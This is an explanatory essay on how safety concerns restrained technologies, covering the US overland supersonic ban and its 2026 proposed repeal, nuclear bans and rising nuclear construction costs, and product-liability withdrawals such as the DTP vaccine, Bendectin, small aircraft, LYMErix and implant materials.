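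The ban probably did not cause Concorde's commercial failure. Even without the ban, the plane would have stayed rare, since most airlines that could fly it on unrestricted routes didn't want it. The ban did keep supersonic passenger service off American land routes, where someone would probably have offered a limited service. It may also have discouraged a successor, though the difficulty of raising money for supersonic flights over the sea suggests that cost was the larger obstacle for a successor too.

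### The proposed repeal

On June 6, 2025, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and put an interim noise standard in its place. Flying's *Trump Orders End to Ban on Overland Supersonic Flight* reports that the order blamed existing regulations for stifling innovation. The deadline passed in December 2025, but the FAA did not publish a proposal until July 2, 2026.

The proposal would let a civil plane fly faster than sound over the United States if its boom at the surface stayed at or below 0.11 psf, about a twentieth of Concorde's. The operator would have to show the FAA, through measurements or modeling, that it could keep to the limit, but it would not need permission for each flight or route. When the FAA wrote the 1973 ban, researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom, and the agency still says it lacks the data to set a tolerable level. The FAA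 chose 0.11 psf because NASA flight tests and a 1980 study of Concorde's distant booms in New England suggested that sounds below that level are not recognizable as booms.

The FAA expects the first operators to meet the limit through a technique known as Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air. At cruising altitude, where the air is very cold, its speed is about 660 miles per hour, and near the ground it is about 760. As shock waves descend into warmer air, they speed up and bend away from the ground. If the plane flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level, the waves turn back up before they reach anyone. In still air under standard conditions, the plane can therefore fly at up to about

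760 / 660 ≈ Mach 1.15

without its boom reaching the ground. What does get through is a low rumble, which NASA compared to background street noise. Wind, temperature and the height of the land all change the limit, so the crew needs good weather data and a way to adjust speed along the route.

Boom Supersonic, which plans to build an airliner, demonstrated the technique on February 10, 2025, with its small XB-1 test plane. In March 2023, it had asked the FAA for permission to fly the plane faster than sound, and it waited more than a year. DLA Piper's *FAA adopts Air Force categorical exclusion for high-altitude supersonic flight testing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency adopted a shortcut for environmental reviews of such tests, which should shorten the wait.

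NASA is trying to make the boom itself quieter. Its X-59 research plane is shaped to keep the separate shock waves from merging on the way down. It first flew faster than sound on June 5, 2026, and a week later it reached its intended Mach 1.4 at about 55,000 feet, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). That flight showed little about the noise, because the boom from an F-15 flying alongside drowned out the X-59's, according to GeekRadar's *NASA now owns the X-59* (2026). NASA took ownership of the plane in November 2026 and plans to fly it over communities and ask people what they hear, much as the FAA did in Oklahoma City. The proposed rule would not allow these quieter booms if they exceeded 0.11 psf.

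As of early December 2026 the FAA had not issued a final rule, so the 1973 ban was still in force. The public comment period closed on August 17. A bill to lift the ban passed the House in March, and a Senate committee approved it in July, according to *Hickenlooper, Bennet, Colleagues Celebrate Bipartisan Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act Clearing Committee* (2026), from Senator John Hickenlooper's office. If the Senate does not pass the bill before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

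A final rule would not be enough to start passenger service. The FAA still has to set limits on takeoff and landing noise, and it does not expect anyone to apply for approval of a new airliner based on this rule alone. The president's order set a deadline of June 2027 for the permanent standards.

Even if the ban ends, what airlines do next will be weak evidence of what they would have done in the 1970s without it. Compared with an ordinary jet, a plane held to Mach 1.15 would save a little over an hour of cruising between New York and Los Angeles, while one flying at Concorde's speed would save about two and a half hours. Airlines that ignore the slower plane might still have bought the faster one, which would remain illegal over land.

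## Telling a ban from a rising cost: nuclear power

Nuclear power stations, unlike nuclear aircraft, work, and more than thirty countries have run them. In a few countries, voters or parliaments stopped them outright. The United States never banned them nationally, but for decades utilities there found them too expensive to build. Safety concerns may have led to both outcomes, but they are easier to trace in a ban, which has a date and a recorded vote, than in a rise in building costs, which can have many causes.

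### Finished plants that never opened

Construction makes up most of the cost of nuclear electricity, while fuel and operation are comparatively cheap. A company that has paid for a plant therefore usually has a strong financial reason to run it, so a finished plant that never opens is hard to explain by cost alone.

Austria planned its plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube northwest of Vienna, as the first of six. Meadows (1987) gives its cost at completion as 8 billion schillings, about $1 billion in 1987 money. Upkeep and the eventual liquidation of the company raised the total to 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion), according to *after the referendum*, a page on the plant's own website. The Austrian anti-nuclear group PLAGE acknowledges that the plant had all its permits in June 1978, when Chancellor Bruno Kreisky decided to let the public vote on opening it.

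On November 5, 1978, Austrians voted against opening the Zwentendorf nuclear plant by 1,606,308 to 1,576,709, or 50.47 percent to 49.53. Turnout was 64 percent, according to *1978 Austrian nuclear power referendum*. Parliament banned nuclear power that December, and the ban is still in force. If 14,800 people had voted yes instead of no, the plant would have opened. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had tied the result to his own political future, so some people probably voted no to try to remove him, and their votes may have decided the result. But he would hardly have called the vote without the protest movement, which had up to half a million members according to Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf*. The vote also came before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, so no reactor disaster had yet turned the public against nuclear power.

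In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, for $65 to $75 million. It finally cost $5.6 billion, including $2 billion in interest, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). LILCO blamed most of the increase on changes that federal regulators required. The state's utility regulator blamed LILCO's managers for $1.4 billion of it and made the shareholders pay that part.

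Federal rules also required a plan for evacuating the area in an accident, and in 1983 Suffolk County refused to take part in one. *Time* reported that the evacuation dispute was the main reason the plant had no license. LILCO ran the reactor at up to 5 percent of full power in 1985, but never at higher power. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, the state legislature created an authority that could close the plant. Governor Mario Cuomo negotiated a settlement, which became final in 1989. LILCO gave up the plant for $1, and in return the state let it raise its rates and helped restore its finances. About six weeks after the settlement, on April 20, 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licensed Shoreham to run at full power (Lochbaum 2012, *All Dressed Up and No Place to Glow*).

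Money does not explain Shoreham's closure well, because customers had to pay for most of the plant whether or not it ran, and closing it cost another $965 million. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for the plant. High bills and slow repairs after a 1985 hurricane did make people angry at LILCO. But without the fight over evacuation, LILCO would probably have received its license years before the settlement, so Shoreham passes the but-for test more clearly than Zwentendorf.

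The 620-megawatt Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines was completed but never operated, although Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* describes Zwentendorf as the only such plant in the world. President Ferdinand Marcos's government began building Bataan in the mid-1970s and finished it in 1984, at a cost of $2.3 billion according to the Inquirer's *Mothballed plant cost $2.3 billion*. His successor, Corazon Aquino, ordered it mothballed on April 30, 1986, four days after the Chernobyl explosion, citing safety and irregularities in its funding. The site is prone to earthquakes. Filipinos finished paying off the loans only in 2007, at a total of 64.7 billion pesos, according to the fact-checking group VERA Files.

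Safety is a weaker explanation for Bataan. The plant passed its main tests without fuel in May 1984, and the first fuel arrived that June. Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, points out that nobody ever loaded the fuel, even though Marcos stayed in office until February 1986. Corruption also gave Aquino a reason to reject the project. A Philippine court later ruled that a $50.6 million commission for arranging the contract was ill-gotten. Aquino might have dropped the plant, Marcos's most expensive project, even without concerns about earthquakes.

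### Phase-outs in Italy and Germany

Italy was running nuclear plants when Chernobyl exploded. In a referendum in November 1987, about 80 percent of voters took the anti-nuclear side. The ballot questions were narrower than a ban, covering matters such as payments to towns that accepted plants, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power and closed the last two reactors in 1990. A later government planned to return to nuclear power, but about 94 percent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima disaster in Japan. Safety was very likely the main reason Italy gave up nuclear power, since both votes came soon after an accident abroad and many Italian politicians and companies wanted the plants.

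A 2002 German law limited how long the country's reactors could run. Angela Merkel's government extended their lives by an average of twelve years in 2010, but reversed itself after the Fukushima accident in March 2011. It shut eight of the 17 reactors within months, and that June the Bundestag voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. The energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the last three closures until April 15, 2023.

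The owners would have kept the reactors running. They sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion, which is good evidence that the phase-out was not a commercial decision. Harrison estimates that protests raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. This is a rough guess from a few hours of research, and it covers only the effect of the protests. Fear of accidents also influenced politicians and voters who never protested.

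### How a learning curve works, and how it can reverse

Companies usually make a product more cheaply as they gain experience. A learning curve expresses this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time total output doubles. The percentage is the learning rate, and the cost after a number of doublings is

cost after n doublings = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

With a learning rate of 20 percent, a product that costs $100 at first costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. If the learning rate is negative, the cost rises with each doubling.

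Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, calculated learning rates for reactors in seven countries that together had built 58 percent of all power reactors. He used overnight cost, which excludes interest during construction. In the United States, this cost fell 23 percent with each doubling of cumulative capacity until builders worldwide had started about 32 gigawatts, in the late 1960s. After that, it rose 94 percent with each doubling.

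Suppose a plant cost $1,000 per kilowatt when world capacity reached the turning point of 32 gigawatts. At the earlier rate, the cost would fall to $770 at 64 gigawatts and $593 at 128. At the later rate, it would rise to $1,940 and then $3,764, more than six times the cost at the earlier rate.

Overnight cost excludes interest, so these figures understate how much delays add to the cost of a plant. At Shoreham, interest was more than a third of the total cost.

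Part of the recorded fall in costs before 1970 may not have been real. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices far below cost, hoping experience would soon make the plants profitable. *A Nuclear Renaissance?*, in The New Atlantis, reports that the two companies lost more than $1 billion. If some of these prices were recorded as costs, they made the fall look steeper and the later reversal sharper.

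### Why American costs rose

Lang didn't study why nuclear power became expensive, though he is often cited as showing that regulation and opposition were the cause. He called growing concern about safety, stirred up by protesters, "a likely root-cause", and noted that the protest movement began in the mid-1960s, shortly before costs started rising. Heninger blames regulation more firmly in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, saying the NRC kept tightening its rules, in what he calls a "regulatory ratchet", until new plants no longer made economic sense. AI Impacts says safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

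That last figure is too high to be the effect of safety oversight alone. Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, found that American nuclear construction costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s from all causes combined, including wages, materials and a lack of standard designs.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) give the most detailed breakdown in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*. They estimate a learning rate of −115 percent across 107 American plants, meaning costs more than doubled each time capacity doubled. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The government database they used lists several causes, including new safety rules, designs that changed during construction, work that crews had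 to redo, and low morale.

Falling productivity was a large part of the problem. Crews took more and more hours to install the same amount of steel and concrete, and their productivity fell five to six times as fast as in the construction industry as a whole. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because poor management left them with missing tools and materials, overcrowded work areas, and crews getting in each other's way.

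Eash-Gates and colleagues then tried to isolate the effect of safety rules on the cost of one component, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed roughly 30 percent of the increase to inspectors and other safety staff interfering with construction, another 30 percent to research and redesign, and the rest mostly to falling productivity that did not stem directly from safety requirements.

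Thirty percent is probably too low an estimate of safety's influence on the cost of that building. One redesign let air cool the reactor in an emergency without an operator's help, which made the steel shell five times as thick, but the researchers counted this under research rather than safety. But the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a whole plant, so the estimate is weak evidence about the turbines or the wiring.

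Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modeled the difference between a well-run American project of 1987 and a typical one. Excluding interest, the well-run plant cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months, while the typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Redone work caused 48 percent of the overrun, low productivity 30 percent, extra financing 18 percent and late supplies 4 percent. They attributed 36 percent of the redone work to the regulator, or about a sixth of the total overrun, before counting any effect on productivity and interest. But the regulator's share is what remained after they assumed how competent the designers and builders were. Both plants also had to meet the rules of 1987, so the comparison leaves out whatever those rules added to the cost of every plant.

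Lack of repetition also contributed to rising costs. Dozens of American utilities ordered plants, often with different designers and builders. Forsyth and colleagues cite an older study in which cost fell by 7 percent each time the same design firm doubled the number of plants it had built, and another in which costs were 35 percent lower when the owner ran construction itself. These findings suggest that firms were still learning, but too slowly to offset the other pressures on cost. Standard reactor designs did not solve the problem. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that for three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest, perhaps because the rest of each plant still differed from site to site.

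Reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident can't have started the decline, though it probably prolonged it. Westinghouse and General Electric received 115 orders from 1970 to 1974 and only 13 from 1975 to 1978, according to The New Atlantis, which attributes the drop to utilities discovering how much the plants really cost. Electricity demand also grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, so utilities needed fewer plants of any kind. Safety and environmental rules are harder to rule out as a cause, because they were already tightening in the early 1970s. After a 1969 oil spill off California helped persuade Congress to require environmental reviews of federal decisions, construction permits that had once taken less than a year took much longer.

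### France, South Korea and China

France is the best test of whether regulation and protest fully explain the rising cost of nuclear power, because one state-owned utility ran the program, the government supported it steadily, and opponents had little power to stop a plant in court. French construction costs per unit of capacity still rose by a factor of 2.4 between 1974 and 1990, according to the New Atlantis. Liu and colleagues say costs at least doubled, and they blame larger, more complex reactors and a switch from a proven American design to a French one.

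Costs rose two to two and a half times in France and about tenfold in the United States, which suggests that American conditions multiplied costs by something like four or five. The comparison is crude because the periods differ and exchange rates distort it. It also can't separate the effects of safety rules from those of lawsuits, scattered ownership and poor site management. Safety may also explain some of the French increase, because French engineers added protections after accidents elsewhere.

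South Korea began building in 1972, after costs had already jumped elsewhere, and its costs fell by 33 percent for each doubling of world capacity, or 12 percent for each doubling of its own capacity. Liu and colleagues found that costs in China halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly steady since. They also found that Chinese builders usually need five to six years for a reactor, about half as long as French and American builders. They give much of the credit to stable rules and to domestic suppliers, whose pumps and tubes can cost half as much as imported ones.

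China and South Korea also regulate reactors for safety and still report affordable plants, so safety rules don't have to make plants unaffordable. Rules that change during construction seem to raise costs more than strict rules that builders know in advance. But Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that hardly anyone has independently checked cost data from these countries. South Korea may also have saved some money by compromising safety. In 2012 investigators found that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of reactor parts.

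Safety concerns probably reduced the number of American reactors, partly through rules that kept changing and partly through disputes that delayed construction. Even without these concerns, utilities would have built far fewer than the thousand reactors by 2000 that the Atomic Energy Commission had forecast. The evidence can't show that safety concerns were the main reason for the decline, which the but-for test requires. The United States still gets close to a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power, so it held back only further growth.

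### Deaths and money

Burning coal kills people through air pollution, so holding back nuclear power costs lives if coal takes its place. Lang estimated how many by imagining that the early growth had continued. In his lower scenario, the world added 30 gigawatts a year from 1985 to 2015, roughly the actual pace of the mid-1980s. It would have had 1,096 gigawatts running in 2015 instead of 383, and the extra reactors would have produced about 69,300 terawatt-hours over the period. Lang assumed that all of this replaced coal and that coal kills 60 people per terawatt-hour:

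69,300 × 60 ≈ 4.2 million deaths

In his higher scenario, construction kept accelerating as it had from 1960 to 1976. Nuclear power would have replaced all coal power by 2000 and then begun replacing gas power, avoiding 9.5 million deaths.

The result depends heavily on the figure for coal. A common estimate for Europe is about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, which would cut the lower total to about 1.7 million. Lang thinks 60 may be too low, because cheap nuclear power would have displaced the oldest and dirtiest coal plants first. A larger uncertainty is whether the growth could have continued. Lang calculates that if the early learning rates had lasted, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of $3,881. That is far cheaper than a coal or gas plant, which is a good reason to distrust the projection.

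Both totals cover all the reactors that the world didn't build, whatever the reason. Safety concerns account for an unknown fraction of those deaths. For comparison, Lang cites an estimate that the reactors the world did build prevented 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.

The estimates for Germany are much firmer, because its reactors were already running and a known decision closed them. Merrifield (2020), a former NRC commissioner, told Congress about a December 2019 study by the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha. They used hourly data from power plants to estimate which ones would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. The economists put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly the value they assigned to some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. In the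 final version, published in 2022, they lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. They also concluded that the phase-out would be worth that cost only if the risk of an accident were far higher than experts believe.

### Restraints undone in 2025 and 2026

On May 15, 2025, Belgium's parliament voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal a 2003 law that had banned new reactors and set closing dates for existing ones. Tihange 1 and Doel 2 still shut permanently later that year, because their owner had planned for closure and did not want to continue.

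After Fukushima, new safety standards and the custom of seeking local consent delayed reactor restarts in Japan. In late 2025, the governor and then the assembly of Niigata prefecture consented to restarting the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and the Tokyo Electric Power Company restarted one reactor there in January 2026, after nearly fourteen years. In 1987, Illinois barred new nuclear plants until the federal government found a way to dispose of nuclear waste. It lifted the remaining ban, on large reactors, through a law the governor signed in January 2026.

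Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In an August referendum, about three quarters of those who voted wanted to restart it, but they made up less than the required quarter of the electorate. Italy's cabinet approved a bill in 2025 to prepare for new reactors, but this did not by itself lift any ban. The coalition that took office in Germany in May 2025 did not plan to reopen any plants.

Restraint that works through cost is harder to undo than a ban. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Faster licensing could reduce delays and interest costs, but it can't by itself restore the suppliers and experienced crews that American builders have lost.

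The Philippines is again debating whether to use the Bataan nuclear plant. In July 2026, during an energy emergency, President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., whose father built the plant, suggested returning to nuclear power to address the highest electricity prices in the region (The Straits Times, *Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos Jr says ‘perhaps time to revisit nuclear energy’*, 2026). In September Senator Erwin Tulfo urged the government to build a new plant instead, for public safety (Lelis, *Philippines should not revive Bataan nuclear plant*, 2026). The government wants 1.2 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2032, about twice what Bataan could supply (World Nuclear News, *Philippines advances plans for nuclear power as energy demand rises*, 2026). In November it was still considering whether to refurbish the plant (World Nuclear News, *The mothballed nuclear power plant*, 2026). It plans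 to award power projects by the end of 2027 (Cepeda, *Ghosts of Bataan*, 2026).

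## Finding restraint where nothing was banned: product liability

Rising costs did more than any ban to stop American nuclear construction, and lawsuits can also make a product too costly. A company may stop selling a legal product because it expects lawsuits to cost more than the product earns. These withdrawals are easy to miss because there is no vote or refused permit to look up, and the company often cites poor sales.

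### How lawsuits remove a legal product

In the United States, someone who thinks a product injured them can sue its maker, and each side normally pays its own lawyers regardless of who wins. Weak claims therefore cost a company money even if it wins nearly all of them.

Most companies insure against such claims. The insurer estimates how many people will sue, what each defense will cost, and how often juries will award damages. It then adds a margin for uncertainty, which can be large because one well-publicized verdict may lead to hundreds of similar claims. Some insurers refuse to cover a product. Its maker must then raise the price, risk its own assets, or leave the market.

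Suppose a company sells a million doses a year of a vaccine that harms nobody. The numbers here are invented. Each dose sells for $10 and costs $5 to make, and the factory costs another $2 million a year. Every year 30 people happen to fall ill soon after a dose and sue. Each case costs $100,000 to defend, and the company loses one in 25, with an award of $1 million. The expected cost of a claim is

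$100,000 + (1/25 × $1,000,000) = $140,000

or $4.2 million a year for all 30. The insurer worries that claims will multiply, so it charges $6 million, or $6 a dose. If the company raises its price to cover this, it loses 130,000 sales for every extra dollar.

| | No lawsuits, $10 a dose | Lawsuits, $10 a dose | Lawsuits, $14 a dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses sold | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 480,000 |
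| Revenue | $10.00 million | $10.00 million | $6.72 million |
| Making the doses | $5.00 million | $5.00 million | $2.40 million |
| Factory | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million |
| Insurance | none | $6.00 million | $2.88 million |
| Profit or loss | +$3.00 million | −$3.00 million | −$0.56 million |

The company would do little better by charging something other than $14, so it stops selling a harmless vaccine even though it wins 24 of every 25 cases. This result depends on buyers caring about the price. If they would buy the vaccine at any price, the company could pass the whole premium on to them.

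Applying the but-for test to an exit like this is difficult because lawsuits and weak demand both reduce profits. Demand can also be weak because people fear the product, and that counts as restraint. The best evidence comes from countries where people sued less and from what companies did after a law limited claims.

### Childhood vaccines before 1986

In the early 1980s three American companies sold the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Its whooping cough component often caused fever and occasionally a seizure. In April 1982 a television documentary, *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage. Parents filed nine lawsuits against the makers from 1978 to 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011).

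Two of the three companies selling the diphtheria-tetanus-pertussis (DTP) vaccine in the United States, Wyeth and Connaught, withdrew in 1984, although Connaught soon came back. That December federal health officials asked doctors to postpone booster doses because supplies were short. Lederle, the third company, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. A dose had cost less than 50 cents at the start of the decade. In 1986 Lederle charged $11.40 a dose and set aside $8 of that for lawsuits.

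Liability was very likely the main reason for these exits. The makers of the whooping cough vaccine left soon after the claims surged, and Connaught said it could not get adequate insurance. Weak demand can't explain the exits, because states required the vaccine for school and millions of children needed several doses each. Low profits did matter, and the number of companies licensed to make vaccines in the United States had already fallen from about 26 in 1967 to 17 in 1980, before most of the lawsuits. A company that earned little from a vaccine had little reason to stay and fight lawsuits over it.

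Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act in November 1986. Since October 1988, families have had to take most claims to a federal compensation program before they can sue a manufacturer. A tax on each dose funds the program, which does not require families to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. The tax on the whooping cough vaccine was $4.56 a dose at first, yet companies kept selling it because they could manage a large, predictable cost better than one that nobody could estimate.

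Later evidence mostly cleared the vaccine of causing brain damage. In 2006 Australian researchers tested 14 people whose brain disease doctors had blamed on it, and found that 11 had a genetic mutation that causes severe epilepsy. The vaccine stayed on the American market, and the shortage lasted months, far less than the ten-year threshold for a serious delay. But the case shows that lawsuits can nearly drive a product that almost every family uses off the market.

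### Bendectin

Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, disappeared from the market without being banned. The drug company Merrell introduced it in 1956, and about 33 million women took it. From the late 1970s parents sued, claiming that it had caused their children's birth defects. In 1980 a panel advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found no such link, and the agency left the drug on the market.

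Merrell stopped making Bendectin in June 1983, a few weeks after a jury in Washington awarded one family $750,000. The company said its insurance cost $10 million a year, while the drug had sales of about $20 million. Around 2,000 claims eventually followed. In 1984 Merrell offered $120 million to settle them, but an appeals court blocked the deal, and the next year a jury in Cincinnati rejected more than 1,100 claims at once. Merrell won almost every other case too.

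Dozens of studies have since failed to show that Bendectin causes birth defects. The rate of birth defects in the United States did not fall after the drug left the market, though at least a quarter of pregnant women had been taking it at its peak. More women also went to the hospital with severe vomiting after it was gone.

Sales had been falling since about 1980, so weak demand was part of the problem, but most of the fall followed publicity about birth defects and so resulted from the safety concern. The comparison with Canada is stronger evidence. The company Duchesnay kept selling the same combination there as Diclectin, while no American company sold it for three decades. The FDA approved Duchesnay's version as Diclegis in April 2013.

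Merrell would probably have kept selling Bendectin without the lawsuits, so the case passes the but-for test. Low expected profits may explain more of the long gap that followed. The FDA declared in 1999 that Merrell had not withdrawn the drug for reasons of safety or effectiveness, which made it easier for another company to copy, but no company had approval until 2013. The drug was old, and women could buy both ingredients, a sleeping aid and vitamin B6, without a prescription, so a newcomer had little to gain from a product with Bendectin's reputation. Some researchers argue that the combination relieves nausea only slightly better than a placebo, which would mean that patients lost less from its absence.

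### Light aircraft and the 1994 limit on old claims

American manufacturers shipped 17,811 private and business aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994. Cessna, the largest maker of small piston-engined planes, stopped building them in 1986, and its rival Piper went bankrupt in 1991. The industry and Congress blamed lawsuits for the decline.

Small planes last for decades, and a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over the crash of any plane it had ever built. The industry's yearly spending on claims rose from about $24 million in the late 1970s to more than $200 million in the mid-1980s. The manufacturer Beech reviewed 203 crashes of its planes between 1983 and 1986. Federal investigators had not blamed design or manufacture for any of them, but victims or their families sued Beech every time. The cases cost an average of $530,000 each, or about $108 million in total.

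The General Aviation Revitalization Act of August 1994 barred most lawsuits against makers of small planes over aircraft or parts more than 18 years old. Cessna's chief executive, Russell Meyer, had promised to build piston planes again if Congress passed such a law. Cessna opened a new factory in Kansas and resumed production in 1996. Industry-wide shipments reached about 2,800 in 2000, three times the 1994 figure. Cessna said in advance what it would do if the law changed and then did it, which is better evidence that liability had held back production than if it had only blamed lawsuits afterward.

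Weak demand explains more of the original collapse, though. Shipments had already fallen to 2,691 by 1983, a drop of 85 percent in five years, while spending on claims was still well below its peak. Fuel prices had jumped, interest rates had passed 15 percent, and the government had cut support for veterans' flight training. Buyers could also choose from a huge stock of used planes. Shipments have never since reached a quarter of the 1978 total.

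The argument that claims over old planes made new ones unprofitable also has a flaw. A company still has to defend those claims if it stops building planes, so only the expected claims on new planes should affect its decision to build more. Old claims can still matter if insurers charge for past and future planes together, or if the company runs out of cash, as Piper did.

Lawsuits probably explain why Cessna built no piston planes for ten years, but they don't explain why the industry shrank so much. People could still fly small planes throughout that period. Many pilots built their own from kits, which also helped kit suppliers because the law generally treated the builder as the manufacturer.

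### LYMErix and its successor

Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, can damage the joints, heart and nerves. In December 1998 the FDA approved a vaccine against it, LYMErix, from the company that became GSK. BioSpace's *Pfizer confident in Valneva partnered Lyme vaccine despite missed primary endpoint* puts LYMErix's efficacy at 76 percent, meaning vaccinated people in its trial caught the disease 76 percent less often than unvaccinated participants.

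Some people reported arthritis after their LYMErix shots, and in December 1999 a Philadelphia law firm filed a class action. The worry had some basis in laboratory research, which had found that part of the bacterial protein in the vaccine resembled a human protein. But a CNN account republished by the Cary Institute mentions only 59 patients with arthritis, well below the number expected in the general population. An FDA panel found no link in 2001. GSK withdrew the vaccine in early 2002, citing "poor demand", and settled the lawsuits the next year for about $1 million.

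Poor demand explains the withdrawal of LYMErix better than it explains that of Bendectin. PolitiFact notes that health officials' recommendations were lukewarm. People needed three doses over a year to prevent a disease that antibiotics usually cure, it was unclear how often they would need boosters, and the FDA had not approved the vaccine for children under 15. The $1 million settlement was trivial for a company of GSK's size. The 1986 compensation program did not cover LYMErix, so GSK could expect more claims, and low sales gave it little reason to accept even a small risk.

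Fear of arthritis, and the lawsuits that publicized it, lowered demand for the Lyme vaccine LYMErix by an unknown amount. A second company had a Lyme vaccine with similar or better trial results and never applied for approval. In an account the Cary Institute republished, the vaccine researcher Stanley Plotkin blamed the failure of a good vaccine on low uptake, which could have come from safety fears or from weak demand for other reasons. Safety concerns probably hastened the withdrawal, but the evidence isn't strong enough to say that LYMErix would have been widely used without them. Vets still vaccinate dogs against Lyme disease, which shows that a vaccine of this general kind can find a market where liability is small and owners worry less about side effects.

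Pfizer and the French company Valneva are now seeking approval for a successor. Like the original vaccine, it works inside the tick. Vaccinated people make antibodies against a protein on the surface of the bacterium. A tick that bites them swallows the antibodies, which stop the bacterium from leaving the tick. The new vaccine covers six variants of the protein, and its designers replaced the section of the protein that had raised concerns about arthritis.

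In the main trial, 9,437 people aged five and over received four doses of either the vaccine or salt water, according to Pfizer (2026). Valneva (2026) reported in March that the vaccine cut confirmed cases by 73.2 percent in the second tick season, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 15.8 to 93.5 percent. The interval is wide because few participants caught the disease, which is also why the trial missed its main statistical goal, according to pharmaphorum's *Pfizer, Valneva shrug off phase 3 Lyme disease vaccine miss*. In a second planned analysis, which counted cases from one day after the last dose instead of four weeks, the reduction was 74.8 percent. Pfizer reported no safety concerns.

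The European Medicines Agency accepted Pfizer's application for review in August 2026, and Scientific American's *Lyme disease is spreading* reports that the company has also submitted its trial data to the FDA. 4investors' *Valneva Aktie* (2026) predicts that the important decisions will come in 2027, by which time people will have gone at least 25 years without a Lyme vaccine. Analysts think Pfizer's vaccine could sell $1 billion a year at its peak, according to PharmaVoice. If it sells well, that will suggest that LYMErix could have found more buyers, although Lyme disease is much more common now than it was in 2002.

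### Implants: lawsuits that hit a supplier

A company can also lose a necessary material because its supplier fears lawsuits. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) examines how this affected American makers of medical implants, such as pacemakers and heart valves.

In the 1980s the company Vitek led the market for artificial jaw joints. The joints began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of plastic for each joint and earned a few thousand dollars in all. They filed 651 lawsuits on behalf of 1,605 patients and spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but its defense took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Suppliers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

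DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and named fear of lawsuits as the main reason. Their revenue from implant polymers was about 0.005 percent of their revenue from other industries.

Galasso and Luo explain the suppliers' behavior with a simple model. Suppose implant makers differ in how much they would pay for a unit of material, spread evenly between zero and $1, and the material costs nothing to produce. The supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half of the implant makers buy. If each unit also brings an expected loss of *l* dollars from lawsuits, the best price becomes

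price = (1 + l) / 2

With an expected loss of 40 cents, the price rises to 70 cents and only 30 percent buy. Once the expected loss passes $1, no implant maker would pay enough to cover it, so the supplier leaves this market and keeps selling to everyone else. The implant makers lose far more than the supplier does.

Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. Changes that affected all devices, such as a change in health spending, should have affected both groups equally, so a gap that opened after 1990 probably came from the lawsuits. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose failures would have discouraged inventors anyway. Implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. The decline began in 1990 and grew as more suppliers left.

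The decline might also reflect lower demand, if patients had become wary of implants in general. Galasso and Luo checked this by comparing American companies with foreign ones, which sold to the same patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. Patenting by American companies fell significantly relative to foreign companies. FDA approvals of implants also declined relative to other devices, so the effect was not limited to patents. Patenting of the polymers themselves did not fall, as the model predicts for companies with many other customers.

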